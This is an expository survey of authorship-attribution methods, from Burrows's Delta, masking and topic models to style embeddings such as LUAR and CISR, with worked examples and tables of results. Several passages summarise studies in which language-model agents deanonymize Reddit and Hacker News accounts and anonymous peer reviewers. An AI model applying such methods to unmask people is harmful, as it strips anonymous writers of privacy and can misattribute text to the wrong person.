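Here is an invented case with three words. Rates are per thousand words, with the standardised values after the arrows:

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Disputed text | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (8) | 64 → 0.5 | 68 → 1.0 | 62 → 0.25 |
| of | 35 (5) | 30 → −1.0 | 32.5 → −0.5 | 40 → 1.0 |
| but | 5 (1) | 6.5 → 1.5 | 6 → 1.0 | 4 → −1.0 |

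Delta is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5 for A and (0.25 + 2.0 + 2.5)/3 = 1.58 for B, so A is the more likely author. The word "but" contributes most to B's Delta, even though the disputed text and B differ four times as much in their raw rates of "of" as in their raw rates of "but".

Cosine Delta uses the same standardised values but takes the cosine distance between them, which is 0.11 for A and 1.88 for B. The two measures give different results for a text that shows the same habits more strongly. If a third candidate's values were 1.0, −2.0 and 3.0, double those of the disputed text, Burrows's Delta would be 1.0 and Cosine Delta would be zero.

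Burrows tested Delta on 32 long poems of the English Restoration, 16 by poets in his reference collection and 16 by outsiders. Hoover reports that Delta attributed 15 of the first 16 to the right poet, and that 15 of the other 16 were far enough from every candidate to count as outsiders' work. Hoover's own trial used one reference novel by each of 22 American novelists and tested Delta on 20 more novels by members of that group. He tried eight kinds of word list at 13 lengths, and only two combinations achieved the best result, 19 of the 20 novels attributed correctly. Delta was also worse at ruling out outsiders in prose than in verse.

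Both of the best results came after Hoover removed every word that had more than 70% of its occurrences in a single text. Such words are likely to include characters' names and other words tied to a text's subject. His lists ran to 800 words, and Stamatatos observes that nouns, verbs and adjectives outnumber grammatical words after the first few hundred. Delta with a long list therefore partly measures content, even though it grew out of work on function words.

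### Which words produce the distance

*Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) describes a recent version of Delta called Jensen-Shannon Delta. Pronin and Kazartsev divide each word's frequency by its standard deviation without subtracting the average. No value is then negative, so they can scale the values to sum to one and compare texts by the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

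Rank-Turbulence Delta replaces the values with ranks. A word that ranks r₁ in one text and r₂ in the other contributes in proportion to

|1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α+1))

The setting α determines how much the top of the list counts. A fall from first to second place adds ten times as much as a fall from 100th to 200th when α is 1, but only about 1.4 times as much when α is 1/12.

Pronin and Kazartsev grouped novels in English, German and French, with 75 per language (three by each of 25 authors), and attributed 639 Russian works by 89 authors. They assigned each Russian work to the author of the nearest other work and weighted all authors equally when calculating accuracy. Rank-Turbulence Delta performed about as well as Cosine Delta, and Jensen-Shannon Delta did at least as well as Burrows's original. They plot the accuracies as curves without stating percentages, so the ranking is the main result.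 The two leading measures were stable with lists of 500 to 2,000 words. Low or intermediate values of α worked best, from which they conclude that words of middling frequency carry much of the signal, and this counts against the view that function words are enough.

Each of these distances is a sum over words, so an investigator can list the words that contribute most. For phrases of three to five words, this breakdown linked Tolstoy with "years ago" and "to begin pacing the room", and Dostoevsky with combinations of "somehow" and "especially". "Somehow" looks like a habit of expression, but pacing the room is something characters do. An investigator can discount such a phrase after seeing it in the breakdown, but not when a method gives only a total.

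The lists vary somewhat with the sample. When Pronin and Kazartsev randomly redrew their sample of 31 works by the two novelists, the overlap between the new and original top 30 words averaged about 16 to 20 words, depending on the measure. The evidence is also spread across many words. Removing the top 100 reduced Burrows's Delta between the two novelists by only 14%, from 0.429 to 0.367. An expert witness could reasonably use the breakdown to check for names and subject words, but shouldn't rest a case on any one word in it.

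### Masking the subject

Another way to keep the subject out is to hide it before counting. Stamatatos (2017), in *Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion*, keeps the most frequent words of the language and replaces the others with symbols. In one version, every letter of a masked word becomes an asterisk. If the list of frequent words includes "again" but not "late", the first sentence of the ferry passage becomes:

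```
The ***** was **** again, so we ****** on the ******* **** and ******* the **** ***** ******.
```

Another version uses one asterisk per word:

```
The * was * again, so we * on the * * and * the * * *.
```

The program then counts n-grams of words or characters in the masked text. These counts reflect which function words the writer uses, where they appear relative to the masked words, and how the writer punctuates. A sentence with the same structure but about tax returns could produce the same counts.

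The first version also preserves word length, which can reveal a little about the subject. "Scrooge" would still add to the seven-letter words, as it did in Mendenhall's count of *A Christmas Carol*. A short list of retained words leaves out most of the vocabulary, but lengthening it brings back content. Stamatatos found that masking improved existing attribution and verification methods, especially when the known and disputed texts differed in topic. The related method *POSNoise* (2020) keeps a fixed list of words and phrases that it treats as stylistic and replaces topic words with grammatical tags, so "ferry" is replaced by a noun tag and "waited" by a verb tag.

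Masking does not fully separate an author's style from the topic. In *Masking topic-related information to enhance authorship attribution*, Stamatatos (2018) still describes it as unclear how to measure personal style without changes in topic or genre affecting the result.

### Grammatical tags and parses

Grammatical tags can also replace words altogether. "The crab boats" becomes determiner, noun, noun, and a program can count the pairs "determiner noun" and "noun noun" across a text. Tags do not show how words combine into phrases, so the program needs a parser for that. A parser might analyse "on the harbour wall" as a prepositional phrase made up of a preposition and a noun phrase. Researchers call this pattern a rewrite rule and count how often each writer uses it.

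The early results on syntactic features that Stamatatos surveys are mixed. Baayen, van Halteren and Tweedie found that rewrite rules identified authors better than word-based measures, but they used text that had been parsed with human help. When Gamon used an automatic parser, syntactic features did worse than words alone, though combining the two improved the results. Parsing errors add noise to the counts, which may explain the difference. Parsers have improved since then, but Gorman, writing in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, finds that attribution studies still make little use of grammar beyond simple tags.

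### Genre and the choice of words

Function words depend on context more than the case for them implies. A first-person novel uses "I" and "my" far more than a third-person one, even when the same person wrote both. Mosteller and Wallace called pronouns and auxiliary verbs "dangerously contextual" and warned that other function words were "not entirely safe".

Researchers usually respond by leaving out the common words that depend most on what a text is about. Removing personal pronouns improved Hoover's results, for example. Burrows, in *Textual Analysis*, went further and divided the 150 most common words of seventeenth-century verse into three groups. He set aside 27 that were too close to the subject, such as "love" and "heaven". Another 54 were mainly articles, pronouns and verbs, and the remaining 69 were connectives and intensifiers such as "but", "which" and "never". He then had a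 program group forty long poems by similarity. Twenty of them were by a poet who had written at least one of the others, counting three that scholars usually attribute to Andrew Marvell. The program misplaced four or five of these twenty when it used either the 69 words or all 150, and fourteen when it used the 54.

Burrows suspected that the 54 words varied with genre instead, so he added 16 extracts from plays and ten sets of letters. Using these words, he then sorted about 90% of the 66 texts by genre. This supports the reply because it shows that some function words are much more informative about the author than others.

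But the 69 better words failed on the mixed collection. Only 17 of the 38 texts with a companion by the same author grouped with it. John Dryden's two verse plays were among the 17, but none of the other added plays or letters grouped with its author's work in any genre. Even Jonathan Swift's letters to Esther Vanhomrigh did not group with his letters to an archbishop. People may use function words without thinking and still use them differently for different readers.

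Choosing the words carefully therefore works within a genre but not reliably across genres. The *Federalist* result fits this pattern, because the known papers covered various subjects over a quarter of a century but were all political argument. A change of subject alone is a milder test. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) later isolated that change by switching the authors' topics between training and testing.

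### Short texts

Short texts are a problem even when genre and subject stay the same. At three uses per thousand words, Hamilton would write "upon" six times on average in a typical 2,000-word paper, and only about one such paper in 400 would lack it. A 200-word passage would contain it 0.6 times on average, and more than half of such passages would lack it.

Very common words are of limited help in a short text. If "the" makes up 6% of an author's words, a 200-word text will contain it about 12 times, give or take three or four by chance. The measured rate will often vary between 4% and 8%, which could easily hide the difference between two authors.

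Maciej Eder concluded from a series of experiments that a sample needs at least 5,000 words for attribution. The *Federalist* papers are shorter, at 900 to 3,500 words, but there were only two candidates and plenty of known writing by each. Grammatical sequences may make better use of a short text, since every word belongs to one. Stamatatos reports that Hirst and Feiguina found pairs of syntactic labels useful for telling authors apart in texts of about 200 words. Neural networks that produce style embeddings can also work with short texts, though their design doesn't limit them to grammar. An investigator can sometimes pool several short texts, such as posts from one account, but only with good reason to believe that the same person wrote them all.

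## The view that subject matter and vocabulary identify an author

A 200-word passage may contain too few function words to identify its author, but a single subject word can still be strong evidence. Suppose candidate A uses "trawler" 0.5 times per thousand words and candidate B 0.01 times. By Mosteller and Wallace's formula, one "trawler" in the passage gives odds of about 45 to 1 for A. If A uses "the" 60 times per thousand words and B 55 times, twelve occurrences of "the" give odds of only 1.05 to 1 for A. Supporters of this view therefore think that an investigator who leaves out subject words ignores some of the best evidence.

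The argument assumes that people's interests are persistent and distinctive. Data on web browsing give this assumption some support. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (2024) compared the weekly top five interests of 1,207 web users. Almost every user had a unique combination. At least 47% kept three or more of their five interests from one week to the next, and fewer than 6% kept none. Browsing is only indirect evidence about writing, but people also reveal their interests and circumstances in what they post. When *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) matched ten Reddit users to professional profiles, an uncommon occupation or language greatly reduced the number of candidates.

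Subject matter and vocabulary should be most useful for identifying an author when the candidates have different interests and the disputed text resembles their known work. Newspapers meet both conditions, since journalists tend to specialise.

### Attribution by topic shares

*Authorship attribution based on a probabilistic topic model* (Savoy, 2013) used 5,408 articles by 20 *Glasgow Herald* journalists from 1995 and 4,326 articles by 20 journalists at the Italian newspaper *La Stampa* from 1994. The articles averaged 725 words at the *Herald* and 777 at *La Stampa*. Five of the *Herald* journalists covered business, five sport, four social affairs, three politics and three the arts.

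Savoy joined each journalist's articles into one long text, leaving out the article to be attributed, and ran LDA on the 20 results. This gave each journalist a set of topic shares. The program then estimated the disputed article's topic shares and chose the journalist with the smallest distance from it. The distance was the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in the two directions:

distance(Q, A) = ½ KL(Q‖A) + ½ KL(A‖Q)

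Suppose a disputed article has topic shares of 0.6 for shipping, 0.3 for finance and 0.1 for weather. Its distance is 0.04 bits from a reporter whose shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.78 bits from one whose shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the program attributes the article to the first reporter.

Savoy compared this method with others, including Delta, a Kullback-Leibler divergence computed directly on function words, and naive Bayes. Naive Bayes multiplies together the probabilities of the article's words in each candidate's known writing, and favours candidates who have written more. These are the accuracies, with the best number of topics for each topic model:

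| Words used | Method | *Glasgow Herald* | *La Stampa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 most frequent | Delta | 63.7% | 76.1% |
| 400 most frequent | Topic model | 74.1% | 75.6% |
| List of mainly function words (363 English, 399 Italian) | Kullback-Leibler | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| The same list | Topic model | 47.6% | 55.9% |
| Larger vocabulary (5,000 English, 9,825 Italian) | Topic model | 82.8% | 91.9% |
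| 5,000 found in the most articles | Naive Bayes | 84.3% | 91.7% |

The topic model clearly beat Delta on the *Herald* but not on *La Stampa*. It did much worse than the Kullback-Leibler method on the list of function words, which suggests that it needs other words. With thousands of words it outperformed both methods, but naive Bayes did about as well without any topics, so the advantage seems to come from the larger vocabulary and not from the topics. That vocabulary still included function words and punctuation, so the result doesn't show how well subject words alone identify an author. Savoy also chose the number of topics using the same articles on which he reports accuracy, which may slightly overstate the topic model's accuracy.

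### Author topics and document topics

Savoy's method counts every word in a journalist's articles as evidence about the journalist. Seroussi, Zukerman and Bohnert (2014), in *Authorship Attribution with Topic Models*, tried to separate what comes from the author from what comes from the particular text. In their model, some of a text's words come from document topics, which describe that text, and the rest come from author topics, which describe its author's writing in general. The program uses texts of known authorship to learn both sets of topics and the proportion of author words in each text. Seroussi and colleagues gave it the starting assumptions that about 80% of words come from author topics and that function words are especially likely to.

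For a new text, the program estimates the document topics and the share of author words, π. The probability of each word for a given candidate is then:

p(word) = π × p(word in the candidate's author topics) + (1 − π) × p(word in the text's document topics)

The program multiplies these probabilities over the whole text, allows for how many texts each candidate has written and picks the candidate with the highest result.

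Suppose π is 0.8, and "harbour" has a probability of 0.004 in A's author topics and 0.001 in B's. If the document topics never produce the word, it favours A by 4 to 1. If the text is about a harbour, the document topics might give the word a probability of 0.01. Its total probability is then 0.0052 for A and 0.0028 for B, so it favours A by less than 2 to 1. The model gives a subject word less weight, but still some, when the text's own subject can explain it.

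Seroussi and colleagues compared the model with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on the frequencies of all words:

| Collection | Authors | Classifier on word frequencies | Author and document topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian High Court judgments | 3 | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| Company e-mails | 72 | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Film reviews and posts, prolific users | 62 | 92.5% | 91.8% |
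| Film reviews and posts, mixed users | 22,116 | 43.9% | 44.2% |
| Blogs, most prolific authors | 1,000 | 33.0% | 43.7% |
| Blogs, all authors | 19,320 | 24.1% | 28.6% |

The full model named the right blogger out of 19,320 more than a quarter of the time, which is impressive but far too unreliable to support an accusation. The classifier beat it only on the prolific film reviewers, for whom it had at least 900 training texts each. A simpler model that used only author topics did worse than the full model on every collection.

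In a further test, Seroussi and colleagues came closer to measuring what content contributes. They removed the words on a standard list of common words, most of them function words, and then used only those words. In the e-mails, which averaged about 70 words, the topic model's accuracy was 59% with all words, 55% without the common words and 19% with only the common words. The classifier's accuracy was 46% without the common words and 28% with only those. In the judgments, where all three judges dealt with varied cases, the topic model did about equally well without the common words (89%) and with only those (91%).

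However, some words outside the list do not reflect subject matter. The list omits some e-mail greetings, such as "hey" and "dear". It also omits "opinion", although one judge uses "in my opinion" in 82% of decisions and another in 58%, apparently out of habit. The e-mail result is strong evidence for using the whole vocabulary, but weaker evidence that subject identifies people.

### Topics that register style

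Topic models also have difficulty separating subject matter from writing habits. When Seroussi and colleagues ran ordinary LDA on film reviews and message-board posts, one topic collected "wanna", "alot" and "haha", while another collected "compelling" and "beautifully". People who write "wanna" often write "haha" too, so LDA groups the two words just as it would group "quay" and "trawler". Seroussi and colleagues saw this as a sign of authors' styles and so tried LDA for attribution, though some of it may reflect the difference between reviews and posts.

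A topic distance therefore measures more than subject. Two people who write about the same films might each have 0.7 of their writing assigned to a film topic, with the remaining 0.3 assigned to the "haha" topic for one and the "beautifully" topic for the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them would be 0.3 bits, more than the 0.218 bits between the shipping reporter and the colleague who wrote mostly about weather and finance. Removing function words first would not change this, because "haha" and "beautifully" are not function words. The topic distances in Sari's and Ai's studies could include differences of this kind.

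Savoy's topics were even less like subjects. When he removed the 400 most frequent words, LDA produced recognisable themes such as Scottish rugby and the government's budget. When he kept them, "the", "of", commas and full stops dominated the topics. One such topic made up between 21% and 39% of the writing of each of the three arts journalists. William Russell differed from the other two partly in a topic that included "film", but also in his frequent use of "she", "her" and "his". John Fowler stood out for a topic rich in "was", "were" and "had", perhaps because he preferred the past tense.

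Separating author topics from document topics helps only in some collections. In the court judgments, the document topics corresponded to types of case, and the author topics consisted mostly of function words and punctuation. Seroussi and colleagues found no such clear division in their other collections. If an author keeps writing about one subject, the model can't separate that subject from the author's writing habits.

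### Identification from what people discuss

Attribution researchers usually try to control for similarity of topic, but Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, use what people discuss as their main signal for identifying anonymous accounts. They had language models summarise what each account revealed and look for a matching account, or give no answer if unsure. Precision therefore counts only the answers given, while recall also counts the accounts left unanswered.

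Their test with film fans relies most directly on interests. They took 9,781 Reddit users who posted both in a general film forum and in more specialised ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. The profiles contained only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more in both. Nearly half had only one film in both, so overall recall was 8.5%.

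Lermen and colleagues got better results with richer profiles. They tried to match 987 professional profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on the technology forum Hacker News, after removing names and links. Recall was 45% at 99% precision, against 0.1% for an older method that compared fixed attributes such as employers and cities. They also split Reddit users' histories in two, leaving a year's gap, and matched about a third of users at 99% precision. The summaries used in that test could include remarks on writing style, so subject matter may not explain the whole result.

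These figures probably overstate recall for people who are trying to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their own profiles, and two halves of one account are likely to be more alike than two accounts that someone keeps separate. Even so, some people are recognisable from their work alone. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used the research scientists described in anonymised interviews to trace 6 of 24 interviews to particular publications.

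Peer review allows a more direct comparison of content and style. Seroussi and colleagues tried to identify the reviewers of a small conference from their published papers. Their model picked the right person from 18 candidates for 10 of 19 reviews. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, ran a larger test on a platform where reviewers sign their reviews. They removed the signatures from 298 reviews and tried to match each review to a paper by the same reviewer among other papers in the same research area, typically 414 in all. For each paper they had the title, the abstract and the authors' reply to their own reviewers.

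| Evidence | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Style | 24.8% | 48.3% |
| Content | 28.9% | 59.4% |
| Both | 34.6% | 63.4% |

Content did better than style, and combining them did better still. The gap between content and style may be wider than the table shows, because a language model re-ranked the leading candidates after reading the full texts, apparently even in the style test. Style measures computed with the subject words masked put the right paper in the top ten only 19.5% of the time.

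Content was also harder to disguise than style. When Wang and Luo had a language model paraphrase the reviews heavily, the information from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, while the information from content barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09 bits, because the paraphrased reviews still asked about the same methods.

### The beat and the writer

Critics object that features like these identify the subject a reporter covers rather than the reporter. If a finance reporter fills in for the shipping reporter, the article will still mention trawlers, and the odds of 45 to 1 will favour the wrong person. Those odds assume that the finance reporter is as unlikely to write about trawlers while filling in as at any other time. The risk is greatest in collections such as Sari and colleagues' newswire stories, whose authors write about very different subjects.

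Savoy's results can't be due to broad beats alone. If each journalist's beat is the first subject that Savoy lists for them, always naming the journalist who wrote most on an article's beat would be right 33% of the time for the *Herald* and 28% for *La Stampa*. The topic model reached 83% and 92%, but it could still have relied on narrower subjects. The *Herald*'s five sports journalists each had a different main topic, and Derek Douglas's included the words "Scotland" and "rugby".

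One safeguard is to use only words that every candidate uses. Savoy tried this with the 653 English and 720 Italian words and punctuation marks that every journalist had used in at least two articles. The topic model's best accuracy was then 72.5% for the *Herald* and 73.3% for *La Stampa*, 10 and 19 points below its best results without this restriction. The smaller vocabulary probably explains some of the loss. But the restriction also prevents the attribution from depending on a word that only one journalist uses.

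Supporters reply that an author's usual subject is legitimate evidence in some cases. An archivist trying to learn which of twenty staff journalists wrote an unsigned shipping report has good reason to consider who covered shipping that year. Journals choose reviewers for their expertise, so knowing an obscure method makes someone more likely to be the reviewer. Wang and Luo drew their candidates from the reviewer's research area, so a match had to rest on something more specific than the general field, although they divided all the papers into only eight areas. The supporters' argument fails when the author may have changed subjects, or when someone may have chosen the subject to implicate another person.

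Subject matter can also narrow a list of possible authors without identifying the right one. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, searched a database of news articles by keywords and by similarity of embeddings, which mostly reflect subject. The true journalist was on a shortlist of 20 for 78% of the articles tested, and on a shortlist of 100 for 93%. But in a separate test of whether a particular journalist had written an article, embedding similarity alone gave an F1 of about 0.5. A language model given measures such as sentence length and punctuation counts scored between 0.62 and 0.65.

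## The view that mixed signals work best

Supporters of mixed signals would use evidence of subject and style together, rather than narrowing the candidates by subject and then comparing their habits. They argue that style and subject are so entangled that removing one always removes part of the other. They think it is better to measure everything and use texts of known authorship to decide how much weight to give each signal.

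There is good evidence that style and topic are entangled. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* that people may write formally about their careers and casually about their hobbies. Even function words can depend on topic. Wang (2026), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, know of no way to remove all of a text's content while keeping its style, and they doubt that one exists.

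The signals can also interact. Suppose frequent semicolons give odds of 3 to 1 for candidate A, and a shipping subject gives 4 to 1. If the two signals are independent, together they give 12 to 1. But if everyone's shipping reports are full of semicolons, the semicolons add nothing once the subject is known, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If A uses semicolons mainly in shipping reports while B uses them equally everywhere, the combined odds are higher than 12 to 1. Only a method that uses both signals can distinguish these cases. When Wang and Luo matched peer reviews to papers, style and content together did better than either alone.

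### What a character trigram captures

Character trigrams mix the two kinds of signal without any special design, because they pick up word endings and punctuation as well as parts of names and subject words. Sapkota, Bethard and colleagues (2015), in *Not All Character N-grams Are Created Equal*, wanted to know which of these do the work. They sorted trigrams into ten types by position and trained a classifier on each type alone. The examples below come from the ferry passage, with an underscore for a space:

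| Type of trigram | Example | 50 journalists, same broad subject | 13 columnists, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a word | "har" | 61.9% | 41.6% |
| End of a word | "ted" | 59.6% | 36.7% |
| Space, then start of a word | "_ha" | 57.0% | 41.9% |
| End of a word, then space | "ed_" | 51.0% | 38.1% |
| Whole word | "the" | 35.4% | 38.1% |
| Middle of a word | "rbo" | 61.0% | 37.8% |
| Across two words | "b_b" | 51.2% | 32.2% |
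| Punctuation first | ",_s" | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| Punctuation in the middle | "n,_" | 12.4% | 46.1% |
| Punctuation last | "ed;" | 36.5% | 37.3% |

The journalists all wrote corporate news. The columnists wrote for *The Guardian* on four topics, and the classifier learned from their articles on one topic and then attributed their articles on another. Trigrams with punctuation in the middle were the least useful type for the journalists and the most useful for the columnists. Trigrams from the middles of words ranked second for the journalists but seventh for the columnists. Trigrams from the beginnings of words did well in both tests.

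Sapkota and colleagues then dropped the three types that mainly capture words: whole words, middles of words and trigrams across two words. Accuracy rose slightly, from 69.2% to 69.3% for the journalists and from 55.6% to 57.0% for the columnists, though only about two thirds of the features remained. They conclude that affixes and punctuation account for almost all the power of character n-grams.

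The most useful trigrams mix style with topic, so this result supports style less than it seems to. The scheme counts word beginnings as affixes, and "fer", "har" and "cra" point to boats nearly as clearly as the full words do.

The position of a trigram can also matter. All 13 columnists often used "sti" inside words such as "existing" and "justice", but only six used it at the start of words such as "still". A plain count combines the two uses. But keeping all ten types separate lowered accuracy for the columnists by two points, perhaps because splitting the counts makes each one smaller and less reliable.

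### Learning from matching and non-matching texts

With a style embedding, a neural network finds its own features. Contrastive training adjusts the network until matching texts have nearby vectors and non-matching texts have distant ones. In one common version, each step uses three texts: an anchor, a match and a non-match. The error is the triplet loss:

loss = d(anchor, match) − d(anchor, non-match) + margin, or zero if this is negative

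Suppose the match starts at a distance of 0.6 from the anchor and the non-match at 0.4, with a margin of 0.5. The loss is 0.7, so training adjusts the network to bring the match closer and push the non-match away. When the distances reach 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is zero and these three texts cause no further change.

Nobody tells the network which features to use, so the choice of pairs decides what it learns. Take an invented comment by someone who avoids capitals: "ferry was late again, waited an hour". Three well-known methods would pair it with different kinds of text:

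| Method | Match | Non-match |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | Same author, any subject: "saw two crab boats from the quay" | Any other author: "Interest rates should fall by spring." |
| CISR | Same author, any subject: "saw two crab boats from the quay" | Another author in the same conversation: "My ferry was an hour late too." |
| StyleDistance | Same habit, another subject: "rates should fall by spring" | Same content without the habit: "Ferry was late again, waited an hour." |

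With the LUAR texts, the network can succeed by using either the missing capitals or the boats. The boats don't help with the CISR texts, because the non-match is also about a ferry. With the StyleDistance texts, the network can use only the capitals, because the non-match has all of the anchor's words and the match has none of them.

### LUAR, CISR and StyleDistance

In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021), Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues trained LUAR on comments by a million Reddit users. LUAR takes short excerpts from up to 16 comments by one user and combines them into a vector of 512 numbers. Each training step takes two sets of comments from each of 128 users and compares all 256 sets with one another, so every set has one match and 254 non-matches.

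LUAR can use anything that distinguishes these users, including their subjects. It seems to depend more on subject with some training texts than with others. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Amazon reviews and tested both versions on both sites. The Reddit version ranked the right author among the first eight for 69% of Amazon reviewers, against 83% for the Amazon version. On Reddit, the Amazon version did so for only 24% of users, against 66% for the Reddit version. The researchers attribute the difference to Reddit's larger size and wider range of topics. A network can't rely on subject if each author in its training data writes about many different ones.

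LUAR performs much better when several texts are pooled. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.76 on single blog posts and 0.96 on sets of five, although LUAR was trained on Reddit comments.

Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues tested how much networks of this kind depend on subject words. They hid nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs during training, which removed nearly half of the text. The resulting networks usually ranked authors only slightly worse than those trained on full texts, and sometimes better. Such a network can therefore identify authors largely from style, though LUAR may not do so when subject words are available. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) found that distances between authors in a fine-tuned version of LUAR tracked differences in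 topic fairly closely and differences in style even more closely.

CISR (content-independent style representation) came out of an experiment by Wegmann and colleagues on the choice of non-matches. They trained networks on 210,000 triplets of Reddit comments, taking the non-matches either from anywhere or from the anchor's own conversation. They then measured how well each network distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs (AUROC):

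| Non-matches in training | Test on random pairs | Test within a forum | Test within a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From anywhere | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| From the same conversation (CISR) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The first network did little better than guessing when both people were discussing the same topic, so it had probably relied on topic. CISR did about equally well on every test, but worse than the first network on tests where topic could help.

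In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object that conversations control only loosely for content. In one of CISR's triplets, the anchor and the match both praise a Spider-Man game, while the non-match asks about an Android version. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-4 write pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, only one of which has a particular stylistic habit. The 40 habits include contractions, long words and the active voice. Half of StyleDistance's training data comes from these sentences and half from CISR's triplets.

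Patel and colleagues also tested whether style or content has more influence on the vectors. For each sentence, the network has to pick the better match from two others, one in the same style with different content and one a paraphrase in a different style. Random guessing would pick the style match half the time. LUAR picked it 3% of the time, CISR 22% and StyleDistance 29%. The test is hard because the paraphrase usually shares many words with the original. But StyleDistance was designed to ignore content and still placed the paraphrase closer about 70% of the time, which suggests that content is very hard to remove from vectors of this kind.

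A good score on such a test doesn't mean that a vector identifies authors well, and a newer benchmark, STEB, reports the two abilities separately. Miralles-González and colleagues compared the three methods on PAN tests that ask whether adjacent paragraphs of Reddit posts have the same author. These are the F1 scores, using the better of two versions of LUAR:

| PAN test | LUAR | CISR | StyleDistance |
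|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, topic not controlled | 80.8% | 69.3% | 64.9% |
| 2023, hardest test, topic controlled | 62.3% | 63.9% | 62.0% |
| 2024, topic not controlled | 78.3% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| 2024, hardest test, topic controlled | 60.1% | 65.0% | 63.4% |

LUAR scored 8 to 11 points higher than CISR when subject could help, and 2 to 5 points lower in the hardest tests. It also led by about 4 to 5 points in an intermediate test each year, even though PAN controlled the topic there too. On these figures, an investigator who didn't know what kind of case to expect would do better with the mixed signal. But the training data also differed, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole gap.

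*PersonalBench* (2026), which tests how well language models can write like particular people, uses LUAR as its main measure because it combines syntax, word choice and discourse patterns in a single score.

Methods with different weaknesses might also complement each other. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, used CISR and the language model GPT-4o to tell the human continuation of a passage from one GPT-4o had written. CISR was right for every podcast transcript but only 70% of the fiction. GPT-4o was right for 33% of the transcripts and 96% of the fiction. Abbas concludes that attribution needs hybrid strategies, though this comparison tested each method separately.

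### Contra-X

Contrastive training can also improve an ordinary classifier. In 2022, Ai and colleagues applied it to BERT and DeBERTa, two networks already trained on large amounts of general text. Their method, Contra-X, minimises the sum of two errors:

total loss = classification loss + λ × contrastive loss

The classification loss for a text is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true author. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. The contrastive loss compares each text with the others in a small batch:

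contrastive loss = −ln(sum of e^(s/τ) over texts by the same author / sum of e^(s/τ) over all the texts compared)

Here s is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and τ controls how much small differences count. Ai and colleagues set τ to 0.1 and λ to 1. If a text has a similarity of 0.8 to its one match and 0.6 and 0.5 to two non-matches, the three terms are e⁸, e⁶ and e⁵. The match's term is 84% of their sum, so the loss is 0.17.

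The table compares accuracy with and without the contrastive loss:

| Collection | BERT | BERT with contrastive loss | DeBERTa | DeBERTa with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bloggers | 60.4% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 69.7% |
| Fifty bloggers | 55.2% | 62.0% | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| 62 film reviewers | 97.2% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| TuringBench (human news and 19 generators) | 79.46% | 80.59% | 82.00% | 82.53% |

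The gains were largest for the fifty bloggers, who were also the closest in topic by Ai's measure. The improvement on TuringBench is less convincing, because the TuringBench paper had already reported 80.78% using BERT without a contrastive loss, slightly more than Ai and colleagues reached with one.

The new method improved accuracy for some authors but lowered it for others. Among the fifty bloggers, it misattributed author 12's posts to author 43 less often than plain BERT did, but it misattributed 43's posts to 12 more often. Accuracy for the two together rose from 23.1% to 33.6%. Both had written similar numbers of posts, so an imbalance in the training data is an unlikely cause. Where the overall gains were substantial, accuracy also varied more from author to author, so a higher average can hide a greater risk of misattribution for some of them.

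### Separate encoders for style and content

*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes EAVAE, a more recent method that keeps both kinds of information but stores them separately. It uses one encoder for style and another for content, each a network that turns a text into a vector.

Training has two stages. The first trains the style encoder contrastively on 27.4 million texts by 1.3 million authors. The non-matches include texts by other authors that share many words with the text they are compared with. The second stage uses 132,000 harder pairs, either by one author on different subjects or by different authors on similar subjects. A language model reconstructs each text from its style and content vectors, so the two together must preserve what the text contained. The model also predicts from two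 style vectors whether the author is the same, and from two content vectors whether the subject is similar, and generates an explanation with each prediction. Training adjusts the encoders to reduce errors in these tasks, which pushes information about the author into the style vector and information about the subject into the content vector.

Man and colleagues tested how often the right author or text appeared among the first eight results. The HRS collection contains board-game reviews, news articles, tutorials and two kinds of question-and-answer posts:

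| Method | Amazon reviews | PAN fan fiction | HRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISR | 72.9% | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| LUAR | 95.7% | 66.2% | 41.8% |
| EAVAE, first stage only | 96.1% | 61.2% | 52.7% |
| EAVAE, both stages | 99.0% | 66.2% | 72.2% |

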